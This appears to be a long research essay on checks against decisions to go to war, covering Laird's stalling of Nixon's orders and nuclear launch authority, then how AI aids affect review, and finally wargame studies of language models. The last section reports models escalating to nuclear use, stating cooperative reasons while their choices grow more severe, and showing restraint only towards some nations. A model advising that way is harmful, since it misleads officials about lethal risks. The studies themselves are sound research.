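Richard Betts's study of American decisions, *Soldiers, Statesmen, and Cold War Crises* (1977), found some truth in both the fear that officers want wars and the hope that they will restrain politicians. The military chiefs were generally no more aggressive than the president's civilian advisers about whether to intervene. After fighting began, the chiefs usually wanted to use more force, sooner and with fewer restrictions. Their advice carried the most weight when they argued against using force.

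In 1954, disagreement within the military, Congress and an ally together checked a proposal for American air strikes to save the French garrison at Dien Bien Phu, which Vietnamese forces were besieging. Admiral Arthur Radford, Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, favoured the strikes, but the Army's chief, General Matthew Ridgway, opposed intervention. Congressional leaders told the administration that they would want allies to take part. Britain refused, and President Eisenhower did not intervene.

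Peter Feaver and Christopher Gelpi's *Choosing Your Battles* (2004) supports Betts with figures from 1816 to 1992. When more American political leaders were veterans, the United States started fewer militarised disputes but used more force in those it did start.

By contrast, Sechser's *Are Soldiers Less War-Prone than Statesmen?* (2004) compared many countries and found that those with strong civilian control over their armed forces were less likely to start military conflicts. This is compatible with Feaver and Gelpi's finding because they describe a country where officers advise and civilians decide, while Sechser includes countries where officers hold political power. Officers may be more careful when they have to persuade a sceptical president than when they answer to nobody.

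Sechser's result has the same weakness as Jost's, because a country with dangerous neighbours may both give its generals more power and fight more often. In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), Jessica Weeks found that military juntas started more conflicts than democracies, while civilian-led dictatorships whose elites could remove the leader started about as many as democracies did. That is some reason to think that leaders start fewer conflicts when somebody can hold them to account, with or without a parliament.

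### Objecting to an order and stalling it

Officials can slow a decision by using a recognised right to object or by quietly failing to carry out an order. Melvin Laird, Richard Nixon's Secretary of Defense, did both in April 1969, after North Korean fighters shot down an American reconnaissance plane and killed all 31 people on board. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, wanted to retaliate. *Melvin Laird and the Foundation of the Post-Vietnam Military, 1969–1973* (Hunt, 2015) reports that Laird wrote directly to Nixon to advise against it. He doubted American forces could handle a major confrontation in Korea while fighting in Vietnam, and he thought a strike could cost the administration public support. Secretary of State William Rogers and the director of the CIA also opposed a strike. *Melvin Laird and Nixon's Quest for a Post-Vietnam Foreign Policy* (Hunt, 2014) adds that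 Laird and Rogers threatened to resign. On 19 April Nixon decided not to attack.

All of that was authorised review. The president knew who objected and why, and he could have overruled them or accepted their resignations.

Nixon had also ordered reconnaissance flights to resume with armed escorts, and had announced this publicly. Laird delayed them. He asked the Joint Chiefs for a plan, then started a worldwide study of whether such flights were worth the risk, and did not tell Nixon when he would finish reviewing the plan. Hunt calls Laird's reasons plausible but judges that he was "in effect thwarting Nixon's order". Kissinger counted three presidential orders that Laird had ignored, and feared that grounding the aircraft would teach North Korea that its attack had worked. On 28 April Nixon gave the review of reconnaissance to an interdepartmental committee on which the Secretary of Defense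 had no seat. Because the flights collected intelligence, the delay also left the government knowing less.

A better-known story about Laird is harder to confirm. In September 1970 Palestinian militants hijacked several airliners and held passengers hostage at a desert airstrip in Jordan. According to PBS's timeline *1970 Hijackings*, Nixon told Laird on 8 September to bomb the militants. Laird answered that the weather was unsuitable, and admitted years later that this was an excuse. MPR News' *On the death of Melvin Laird* (2016) traces the story to Laird himself, through his authorised biography.

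Official documents support only part of Laird's account. The State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1969–1976, Volume XXIV*, summarises Nixon's meeting with Laird and others that afternoon and mentions no bombing order, though an order given later by telephone might not appear there. The next day Kissinger told officials that the president's "instincts are to crush the Fedayeen now", meaning the Palestinian guerrillas, and that he might reconsider. Officials at that meeting ruled out a military rescue except as a last resort. Hunt confirms that Laird "took steps to avoid" involving American ships or aircraft in the crisis. It is credible, then, that Nixon wanted to attack and that Laird resisted, but the order and the invented weather rest on Laird's word.

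Later in the crisis, Rogers instead made his objection in front of the president. By 21 September Syrian forces had entered Jordan, and the White House was considering whether to back an Israeli ground attack on them. According to the Nixon Library's transcript of the diary of H. R. Haldeman, Nixon's chief of staff, Rogers urged the president to wait for more information and accused Kissinger of withholding some. Haldeman heard this from Kissinger, who was not neutral. Nixon chose to support the ground attack anyway, and the Syrians withdrew before Israel launched one.

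### The right to be wrong

Feaver's *Armed Servants* (2003) gives the standard argument against what Laird did with the reconnaissance flights. Feaver treats civilian leaders as employers and the armed forces as their agents, who can "work" as directed or "shirk". Officers usually know more than civilians about how a battle will go. But how much risk a country should run, and for what purpose, is not a technical question, and elected leaders answer to voters for their choice. Civilians therefore have what Feaver calls a right to be wrong. Officers should advise candidly and, if overruled, carry out any lawful order.

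Feaver was writing about soldiers, and Laird was a Senate-confirmed civilian, but the reasoning still mostly applies to him because his authority over the armed forces came from the president. It applies more strongly to a software developer. A developer who designed a planning system to delay a president's orders without telling him would be doing what Laird did, but without having been appointed or confirmed.

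The reply is that accountability depends on voters being able to punish a president afterwards, which they can do after a foolish air strike but may not get the chance to do after a nuclear exchange. If an official is sure that an order will cause an irreversible disaster, a false weather report looks like a small wrong. Feaver's position also allows more refusal than its slogan suggests, because officers have a legal duty to disobey clearly unlawful orders, and civilian officials can resign.

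Even so, the case for secret stalling is weaker than the famous examples suggest, because officials tell stories about the times they were right. Stalling can also block a step back from war. James Jeffrey, the American envoy for Syria, told Defense One in 2020 that his team had been "playing shell games" to hide from the country's leaders how many troops remained there, after Trump had ordered most of them out. Jeffrey thought he was preventing a mistake, as Laird did. A president who finds out will probably give the work to someone else, as Nixon did, so an official who stalls one order may have no say in the next.

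An open refusal avoids most of these problems. It gives the leader a chance to answer the objection, and it leaves a record for Congress or an inquiry. It may still fail, since the president can find someone more willing. I don't consider that a defect in the rule, because any check that leaves the final decision with an elected leader can fail.

### One person and the nuclear arsenal

The decision to use nuclear weapons has the fewest formal checks, even though a mistake there would be worst. An American president can order their use without the agreement of Congress, the Secretary of Defense or anyone else. A military aide stays nearby with a case of strike options. The president may consult advisers, chooses an option, and proves his identity with codes from a card. Officers then send the order to the crews. Missiles in silos could launch within about five minutes, and those on submarines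 within about fifteen. At several points two people must act together to confirm that the order is genuine, but nobody is responsible for deciding whether it is wise.

The president's sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons began as a check on the military. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, President Truman ordered that nobody should drop another atomic bomb without his express approval. Sole authority became a way to bypass review only later, when long-range missiles cut the time for a decision to minutes.

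Officers can, in principle, lawfully refuse an order. At a Senate hearing in November 2017, Robert Kehler, a retired general who had commanded the nuclear forces, said that officers would not carry out an illegal order. When a senator asked what would happen next, he said he didn't know exactly. In the last weeks of Nixon's presidency in 1974, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told commanders to check with him before acting on any unusual order from the White House. He had no clear authority to do so, and nobody knows whether the commanders would have complied.

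In *The President and the Bomb* (2018), Betts and the lawyer Matthew Waxman proposed that, unless the United States were already under nuclear attack, the Secretary of Defense would have to certify that a nuclear launch order was valid and the Attorney General that it was legal. Other proposals would require Congress to declare war before any first use. Opponents worry that extra signatures would slow a response to an incoming attack and make American threats less believable to allies who depend on them.

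Speed is a good argument against requiring more approvals only when missiles are already on their way. A president considering a first strike in a worsening conventional war would usually have hours or days, and two more approvals could fit into that time. The objection about allies is harder to dismiss, because the United States has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first, and some allies rely on its keeping that option. Two officials whom the president appointed and can dismiss would be a modest safeguard. But they would have to put their names to the order, and if they refused, the president would at least have to find replacements before going ahead.

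## How AI aids can weaken or strengthen the checks

Requiring two officials to sign a nuclear order is a weaker check if both learned about the crisis from the same AI-written summary, even though the requirement itself has not changed. AI aids could weaken many checks in this way, as a side effect of useful work. The argument for building the existing delays, disagreements and reviews into new software assumes that this will happen unless designers prevent it.

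Direct evidence is scarce. In *Technology and tactics*, Assaad and Williams (2026) knew of no AI aid that governments use to decide whether to resort to force, except indirectly through intelligence collection and analysis. The argument here therefore relies on experiments with individuals, AI's effects on targeting and staff work, and reasoning about how organisations behave.

### Less time to object, and fewer people to do it

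Officials need time to form objections. Suppose that, after the attack on the warship, Central Command needs until evening to send its options, and a State Department official uses the afternoon to ask the host government whether the aircraft may take off. If software delivers the options by noon and the principals meet at one, the official has no answer yet and probably keeps quiet. The chair could still hold the meeting in the evening, but waiting looks like hesitation once the principals have a finished plan. This is an inference, as no published exercise seems to have counted the objections that staffs raise with and without AI aids.

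Hill and Gerras (2026), professors at the US Army War College, predict how people will respond when recommendations arrive faster than they can examine them. Some will approve recommendations in bundles, so an official who agrees to "the coastal package" may not know that it includes a port. Others will accept whatever the software recommends. Still others will change its settings without permission, such as by asking for less detail or letting it handle more decisions alone. Hill and Gerras offer no data, and they are writing about intense combat, in which the enemy helps to set the pace. They conclude that armed forces will probably have to let machines decide more. That doesn't follow for a cabinet considering whether to start a war, because a cabinet can usually slow down. But their point about settings still applies, because an aide who sets the summarising software to one page limits,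 perhaps without noticing, how many departments' doubts the principals will read.

Software can also do the work of the person who would have objected. A 2024 article in War Room, the Army War College's online journal, promoted an AI "strategic advisor" that students and faculty had tried in a seminar. Planners would discuss escalation with it instead of relying on "well-intentioned but uninformed projections", and it would suggest options to replace the menus that tired staff officers put together in a hurry. The complaint about tired officers is fair, but officers often find out what is wrong with a plan by drafting it. A captain who has to write the paragraph on retaliation may telephone someone who knows the country and come back convinced that the strike is a bad idea. The captain has less reason to make that call if software writes the paragraph.

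Targeting staffs have already shrunk. According to *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), twenty people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had needed more than two thousand. They used the Maven Smart System, which combines sensor data to help identify targets. Most of the two thousand presumably handled data and had no say in whether to fight, so the figures show how far a staff can shrink but not how many objections disappear with it.

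Poor software may protect the staff's role for a while. Military Strategy Magazine reported that the language models in a War College experiment with officers from the Army's Northern Command lacked reliable calculation, geographical reasoning and long-term memory. Better models will remove those faults, and officers will then have one less reason to keep checking.

### One source behind several opinions

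Assaad and Williams describe a hypothetical aid for deciding on the use of force. Some of its models scan sensor data for departures from peacetime activity, while others search intelligence reports, news and transcripts for anything unusual. The software combines the results into a threat analysis, which goes both to the leader and to further models that propose ways to attack. If the software mistakes an exercise for preparations for war, the leader sees a threat and options that fit it, and the fit looks like confirmation of the threat.

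The problem grows if several departments use the same analysis. The president may be reassured that Defense, State and the CIA agree, when all three have repeated one judgement. Together they then protect no better than one reviewer would, as in the earlier arithmetic.

Rival agencies can buy different software but may still depend on a small number of suppliers. Erskine and Miller recount that in late 2024 Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI each made agreements with defence-industry partners to supply AI for national security work. Different models also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The errors of the larger and more accurate models were highly correlated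 even when different companies had built them. Test questions differ from crises, but these results suggest that a second model provides a weaker second opinion than it appears to.

Erskine and Miller worry more about the opposite outcome, in which rival agencies' AI systems disagree. If officials merged the competing assessments into one recommendation, that recommendation might contain only the points on which all the systems agreed. They argue that in a nuclear crisis, having several AI assessments would make it even harder for a leader to understand or question any of them.

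Competing assessments could also preserve a useful disagreement. Suppose an intelligence agency's software, which uses intercepted calls, puts the chance that a local commander fired on the warship without orders at 70%, while Central Command's software, which uses satellite images, puts it at 20%. If somebody asks why the figures differ, the president may learn that the difference depends on whether one intercepted call is genuine, and analysts will know what to check next. If nobody asks, the president may pick the figure that suits him, or average the two to 45%, and never hear about the call. So competing systems help only if each agency still employs people who can explain its figure, and those may be the people whose work the software has taken over.

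### Conclusions that skip the offices in between

Agencies can comment on a written estimate before it reaches leaders. In 2002 the State Department's intelligence bureau could record its doubts about Iraq's nuclear programme because the agencies had to agree on a text before it went to the White House and Congress. If leaders had instead read a probability that a model had calculated from the same raw reports, the bureau would have had no draft to dissent from.

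Some people in the industry want to shorten this route. Stanley McChrystal, a retired US general, and Anshu Roy of the AI company Rhombus Power argued in 2023 that governments should reorganise decision processes designed around human inputs. The claim that this would silence dissent is again an inference, but officials have bypassed reviewers without AI. In 2002 a Pentagon policy office briefed White House officials on supposed links between Iraq and al-Qaeda that the CIA doubted. The Pentagon's inspector general later called this inappropriate, though not illegal. Software would bypass reviewers routinely, without anyone having to choose to do so.

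Bypassing offices can also strengthen a check, because those offices sometimes keep bad news from leaders, as in the governments that Jost calls fragmented. If Nehru had had software in 1961 that let him search border reports directly, and had used it, he might have seen how exposed his outposts were.

### How readily people accept a wrong recommendation

Researchers have measured deference to AI advice more directly than any other way an aid could weaken a check. In May 2025, Kahn and her colleagues had 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, identify aircraft in pictures as friendly or enemy. The cadets had ten or seven seconds per picture and judged by wing and tail shape. After most answers, they received a recommendation, supposedly from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was right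 and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. These people were also 25 or younger and had attended university.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds | 1,592 | 516 |
| Changed to a wrong recommendation ("automation bias") | 9.0% | 3.9% |
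| Did not change to a correct recommendation ("algorithm aversion") | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| Estimated chance of following the advice when it was wrong, adjusted for background and skill | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The 9.0% and 3.9% appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong. About half the advice was wrong, so the estimates in the last row are roughly twice as high. By either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public.

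It is doubtful that the 45% figures show, as Kahn and her colleagues suggest, that people reject good advice much more often than they accept bad advice. If 702 people each had five easier rounds, and four of the nine versions of the experiment involved AI advice, there would have been about 1,560 easier rounds with AI advice, close to the reported 1,592. The total therefore seems to include people who had already given the correct answer and had nothing to change. Kahn and her colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the software from confidence in one's own answer.

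Rejecting good advice can be deadly. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had identified the plane correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it. An aid that displays a fact plainly can act as a check on people under such stress if they believe it.

The cadets trusted the AI system and the human analyst about equally. They changed their answers in 6.5% of cases after AI advice and in 6.1% after human advice, a difference that could be due to chance. The description of the source had a larger effect. They changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the researchers called the source extensively tested and 4.6% when they called it still in testing. Kahn and her colleagues see this as good judgement, which it would be if the descriptions were informative.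 In this experiment, however, the "tested" sources were wrong as often as the others. In a ministry, the supplier or the office that bought the software may write the description, so a recommendation could gain authority from a claim that nobody has verified.

The reason the cadets did better is also unclear. They identified 77% of the aircraft correctly in the practice rounds, against 52% for the public, so they had less need of advice, although the gap in automation bias remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. They had more training in AI, but they also took the test three years later, when AI was more familiar. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited took part, in return for a few bonus points. The results are good evidence that some future officers resist wrong advice about aircraft, but much weaker evidence about how a general or a president would treat a forecast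 of another government's intentions, with no picture to compare it with.

The public sample came from earlier work by Horowitz and Kahn (2024), *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, which tested 9,000 adults. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little more relied on it too much, but this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. If leaders follow the same curve, a minister who has used a chatbot for a few months may be more at risk of over-reliance than one who has never used one. But very few people in the survey knew much about AI. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly, compared with 33 of the 236 cadets.

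Adding a second person doesn't necessarily prevent errors. In a simulated flight task, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000), in *Automation Bias and Errors*, found that crews of two followed wrong automated directions as often as people working alone, and were as likely to miss problems the software had not flagged. Training made people less likely to follow wrong directions but no less likely to miss problems. Kahn and her colleagues tested only whether people follow wrong advice. Missing what the software leaves out may matter more before a war, because if a briefing doesn't mention that an ally will close its airfields, the reader has no wrong statement to reject.

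More accurate software may make people less careful. Lyell and Coiera (2016), whose review Kahn and her colleagues cite, found that people made more errors from over-relying on an aid when it was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. If an aid is right about fuel and weather every day for a year, planners could come to trust its forecasts of retaliation more than they should.

People disagree about whether soldiers defer in this way in war. Users of Lavender, the Israeli targeting system, told reporters that they spent about 20 seconds on each person it marked. Kahn and her colleagues think that early reports of decisions made in seconds were probably wrong, and that how the system was used reflected how much uncertainty Israeli commanders would accept. If they are right, commanders loosened the check on purpose.

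### Trust and persuasion

Senior officers say they are selective about which AI they trust. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Each officer read several descriptions of a fictional AI technology that the Army uses in a large war against a strong enemy. The descriptions varied at random in nine ways, including the technology's precision, its independence from human control, the number of civilians killed and who regulated it. The officers then rated their trust, which Lushenko converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

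Trust averaged 0.70 for the most precise technologies and 0.59 for the least precise. It was higher for collecting intelligence (0.68) and protecting troops (0.66) than for strikes, and higher when people kept some control and international rules applied. Lushenko takes this as evidence against the claim that soldiers defer to machines uncritically. But the officers rated descriptions rather than making decisions with an aid, and a person who prefers tested, supervised software can still accept its wrong answer when tired. The scenarios also concerned a war that had already begun.

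Precision is a sensible reason to trust software that locates a launcher, because testers can compare its answers with the launcher's real position. They can't check a forecast of retaliation this way, so a decimal place is not a good reason for an officer to trust it.

Recommendations can also persuade people by being well argued. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The participants were not officials deciding on a war, and advisers with secret information and years of experience may be harder to persuade. Even so, a leader who finds an AI-written case for a strike convincing has learned very little about whether the strike is wise.

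The same ability could also help people who question the planners. A diplomat's hesitant warning may sound weak beside an officer's firm estimate, and a language model could help the diplomat state it clearly and quickly, with the evidence attached. If only the planners have the model, the warning will sound even weaker by comparison.

### What an inquiry could find out afterwards

Inquiries into past wars depend on documents. Lord Goldsmith's early doubts about the legality of invading Iraq survived in writing, so the Chilcot inquiry could criticise how the British government settled the question. If a legal adviser in a future crisis has a language model revise a single draft as new facts arrive, the final version might contain no trace of earlier doubts. An inquiry might also want to know why software rated Iranian or Chinese retaliation unlikely. It could read the rating, but the calculations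 behind it don't amount to reasons that a person could follow, and the supplier may have replaced the model since.

Software could also improve the record. A system that kept a timestamped copy of every question, source and answer would show an inquiry what the president had read by a given time, which meeting minutes often don't. The record would show what the model advised, but not why. As far as anyone outside government knows, no inquiry into a decision to go to war has yet dealt with an AI recommendation, so the claims that AI would weaken or improve the record are both predictions.

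Logan, in the collection edited by Erskine and Miller, proposes a way to hold leaders to account even when nobody can see how the software works. Judges at the international tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia accepted DNA tests and satellite images, although they couldn't examine either technology as an expert would. They considered whether the evidence was authentic, whether other evidence supported it, and whether the parties could challenge it. Logan would judge AI's part in a decision to use force in the same way.

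For the strike on the coastal battery, an inquiry that followed Logan's approach would ask whether anything besides the software's output indicated that the capital had ordered the attack, whether an official had been able to dispute it, and whether the output on file was the one the president saw. These questions are a practical answer to the worry that opaque software makes accountability impossible. But the inquiry may find no supporting evidence and no challenge if nobody sought either at the time. Logan's approach works best if the government has kept its reviewers, and it cannot make up for their absence.

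Toni Erskine and the sociologist Jenny Davis make a broader claim, which Erskine and Miller summarise in their article. They argue that states can learn as institutions, by looking back at what they did and then changing their own rules and habits. Their example is Britain after the Iraq war, when the government followed the Chilcot inquiry with a review of how officials share information and advise ministers. They expect AI aids to obstruct this kind of learning in four ways:

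- Software reroutes information, which breaks established chains of command and lines of accountability, at least for a time.
- Opaque models leave gaps in the account of how officials reached a decision.
- Deference to software becomes part of the organisation's procedures, for example when a ministry shortens the time for checking a forecast and later drops the check as redundant.
- Models trained on past data favour what the state has done before, so new interpretations and options don't come up.

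Erskine and Davis call the result *institutional atrophy*, the weakening of an ability through disuse. They expect a state in this condition to respond less to foreign criticism of its wars and so become more likely to break the rules on using force. They have no data and present this as a provocation for others to test.

The point about procedures is the most convincing because it requires no unusual technology or bad intentions, and each step would look like a sensible administrative change. The use of past data could weaken or strengthen the checks. Software that reminded Johnson's officials at the right moment of their war games on bombing North Vietnam would have helped the government learn from its own work. States also learn slowly without AI. The Chilcot inquiry reported thirteen years after the invasion of Iraq, so it is fairer to compare AI aids with that record than with a government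 that always learns.

### Judgement, with and without help

*AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom* (Renic, 2026) examines how AI affects decision-makers. The just war tradition, a body of thought about when war is morally permissible, requires leaders to ask whether a war has a reasonable prospect of success. For limited strikes, some of its writers also ask how likely the strike is to lead to a wider war. Renic thinks neither question can be left to forecasting software, because someone first has to decide what success means. For Ukraine, it could mean retaking Crimea, recovering the territory lost since 2022, or surviving as an independent state, and the chances are different for each.

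Libya is Renic's clearest example. In 2011 software would surely have predicted, correctly, that NATO's side would defeat Muammar Gaddafi's forces, but the country then fell apart politically. The forecast would not have made leaders ask what sort of peace they wanted. Renic fears that leaders who get used to receiving a percentage chance of success will stop asking what counts as success.

Renic also warns of *action bias*, the tendency to do something when doing nothing would be better. Goalkeepers show it when they dive for penalties instead of staying in the middle. A screen that ranks five ways to strike may encourage a leader to choose one, especially if "wait" is not on the list. Renic therefore wants governments to keep some slack in the process, even though it is inefficient, so that people have time to weigh political, legal and moral considerations.

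Much of Renic's evidence concerns people who had no AI. American officials in Vietnam relied on body counts and other misleading statistics that they had chosen themselves. Many Western and Russian experts expected Ukraine to collapse within days of the invasion in February 2022. Renic admits that the record of human judgement about war is dismal, so the argument holds only if AI makes that judgement worse. No study has tested whether leaders' judgement declines as they use such aids. The argument is stronger on what a war is for, a question that better forecasts cannot answer.

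The philosopher Karina Vold, another contributor to the collection, argues that AI could improve judgement but leaves open whether the benefits outweigh the risks. Vold starts with how commanders think. In a study based on 30 interviews, current and former NATO commanders and senior staff officers described relying on professional judgement, discretion and intuition. A 2023 US Army planning handbook allows a commander to have the staff develop only one course of action when time is very short. Software that combined data on terrain, weather and the state of each side's forces could let the staff compare several in the same time. Vold also suggests diagrams that help commanders picture how a plan would unfold, and wearable devices that warn exhausted people when they are no longer thinking clearly. President Bush's advisers, for example, met on 12 September 2001 after very little sleep.

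If software let a staff compare five plans in the time it used to take to prepare one, reviewers would have more to disagree about, which would strengthen the check. But Vold also wants software to limit the number of options that a staff has to develop, which could weaken it. If software had ranked the three options that Kennedy listed on the first morning of the Cuban missile crisis, he would have had a better-informed choice, but only among ways to attack Cuba. The blockade became an option because McNamara went beyond the list. Software could have helped him do that sooner if someone had asked it which options were missing.

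Experiments in other fields give reason for caution about combining people with AI. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which Lushenko cites, pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, and the losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Most of the AI systems tested were far weaker than today's, but the pattern is directly relevant to crisis advice. An aid is most likely to improve a forecast of how a foreign government will react if experienced diplomats are still better at it than the software. Crises are so rare that neither the diplomats nor the president can easily find out whether the diplomats are better.

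## How AI models behave as crisis advisers

Displacing some diplomats and lawyers with software would matter less if the software itself urged caution. In the case of the damaged warship, a language model might point out that a local commander could have fired without orders and recommend waiting for the next satellite pass, more bluntly than a junior official would dare. Researchers have looked for this kind of restraint mostly by having models run imaginary countries.

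### The first games and their successors

Most later work responds to *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). In each of its games, copies of one model played eight countries for 14 simulated days. The 27 possible actions ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack, and a separate model described the consequences. Some games began in peace, others after an invasion or a cyberattack. The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a raw version of GPT-4 without the usual training on human preferences. All five models escalated in some way. Escalation was sudden and hard to predict, arms races developed, and in rare cases a country used nuclear weapons. The raw model escalated most, which suggests that a model's restraint comes partly from training on human preferences.

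In the same year Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, in *Human vs. Machine*, compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional US-China crisis. The models broadly behaved like the experts, but they could be more aggressive, and their choices changed with details of the scenario.

Newer models did not reliably behave more calmly. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other side's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, were used in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war happened three times, twice because the game randomly escalated a model's choice to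 simulate an accident. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

The models' refusal to concede may simply have been good play, because Payne's rules rewarded escalation. Whichever side chose the more escalatory action gained territory, in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a side that lost enough territory lost the game. In 1962, Kennedy's promise about the missiles in Turkey helped to end the crisis. Under these rules, that concession would only have lost him territory, and an air strike on Cuba would have gained him more than a blockade.

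Other simulations have ended less badly. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary from a London defence think tank, describes games in which nuclear use usually stayed limited and the most common endings were stalemates, pauses or bargaining.

Models' choices also tend to get harsher as a crisis goes on. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated conflicts with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, and checked whether the targets they picked complied with the laws of war. All three models sometimes attacked civilian objects, with an average of 3.47 attacks per simulation for Llama and 0.90 for Gemini. Drinkall's measure of the civilian harm the models would tolerate rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. These choices concern how to fight rather than whether to fight, but a cabinet often approves a war and a first list of targets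 together. Drinkall concludes that choosing a model means choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept. If so, lawyers and ministers have a reason to help choose the model, a decision that might otherwise be left to a procurement office.

Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, found a similar rise in severity when they gave six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.2, the same crisis exercises that students at American universities had done. Every model's choices became significantly more severe between the first and second rounds. The students' choices did too, so the scenarios probably explain part of the rise. The models picked the students' action 25% to 54% of the time in the first round, but only 16% to 33% in the second. The models' written reasons mostly stressed cooperation, stability and reducing risk, so an official who read only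 those reasons might not notice that the advice had become more severe.

### What changes the advice

A deadline can greatly change how a model behaves. In Payne's games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons and lost all four games against other models. In games with a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons every time and won six of eight. Payne suspects that training on human preferences made the model reluctant to escalate, but that the prospect of certain defeat could overcome this reluctance. He cannot prove this from outside the company. He also built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other details of those scenarios may explain some of the change.

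A simpler game supports the idea that deadlines matter. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had two players choose repeatedly between attacking and doing nothing. Each did best by attacking while the other held back, but both did better at peace than when both attacked. When the players did not know how many rounds there would be, 65% of games ended in war. When they knew there would be exactly ten, every game did. Game theory predicts this. Restraint in the tenth round can't earn any future goodwill, so both sides should attack. Since both know that, restraint in the ninth round earns nothing either, and so on back to the first. The result is therefore evidence that the models follow a textbook argument more than that they tend toward war.

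Letting the players exchange messages, which committed them to nothing, reduced war to 42.5% of games. A third player raised it to 81.3%.

The goal that people give a model may matter even more. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) describe a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states, both played by AI. The states avoided war when they set their own aims, and avoided it again after one of them received new tactical nuclear weapons. Then the designers told that state to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson suggest that a game's goals produce escalation, rather than a model's disposition. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, instead blame training text that contains far more about coercion than about backing down. League and Dawson ran each version only a few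 times and say they cannot tell which explanation is right. The result is a practical concern under either explanation, because a planning staff nearly always has an objective. Officers who ask how to reopen a shipping lane on their government's terms are giving the software the kind of instruction that preceded nuclear use in this game.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, from the think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, is the closest test of a model as an adviser. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 76 crisis scenarios and asked eight models what a given nuclear-armed state should do in each. The five options were not to escalate, to threaten conventional force, to use conventional force, to threaten nuclear force, or to use nuclear force. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. But the share of answers that recommended either threatening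 or using them ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models.

The advice also depended on which state was asking. Across all models, nuclear threats and nuclear use made up 31% of the advice to North Korea and 10% of the advice to the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because states have different doctrines, and some models did take account of China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

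An informal test of later models is harder to explain away. Fitoussi (2026), in *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, asked models to lead a fictional country whose enemy was about to kill 1,000 of its civilians. They could stop the attack only by ordering a strike that would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ordered the strike in none of 32 trials when the enemy civilians were American, and in 27 of 32 when they were Chinese or Iranian. A larger model from the same family, Opus 5.5, did not behave this way. The samples are small and the dilemma is artificial. Still, a model that is restrained only towards its makers' friends would be a poor check on a government, because governments seldom consider bombing their friends.

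Chance also affects the advice a model gives. Jensen and colleagues put every question to each model five times and shuffled the options. All five answers matched on only 43% of the crisis questions. On 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear option in others, so an aide who disliked the first answer could ask again and might get a different one. A consistent model is not necessarily cautious, since Gemini was the most consistent in these crises but also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

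### Telling a model to be careful

If instructions can make a model more aggressive, they might also make it less so. Elbaum and Panter (2025) tested this in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* by rerunning the peaceful version of Rivera's game with Mistral 7B, a small model with little safety training. They either lowered its *temperature*, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words, or added a short passage to its instructions. They ran each version ten times. Actions scored from −2 for peace talks or disarmament to 60 for a nuclear attack.

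| Change to the model | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | – |
| Add a 50-word summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Ask it to write out how to balance its aims against the risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Lower the temperature to 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Lower the temperature to 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Ask it to write out ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

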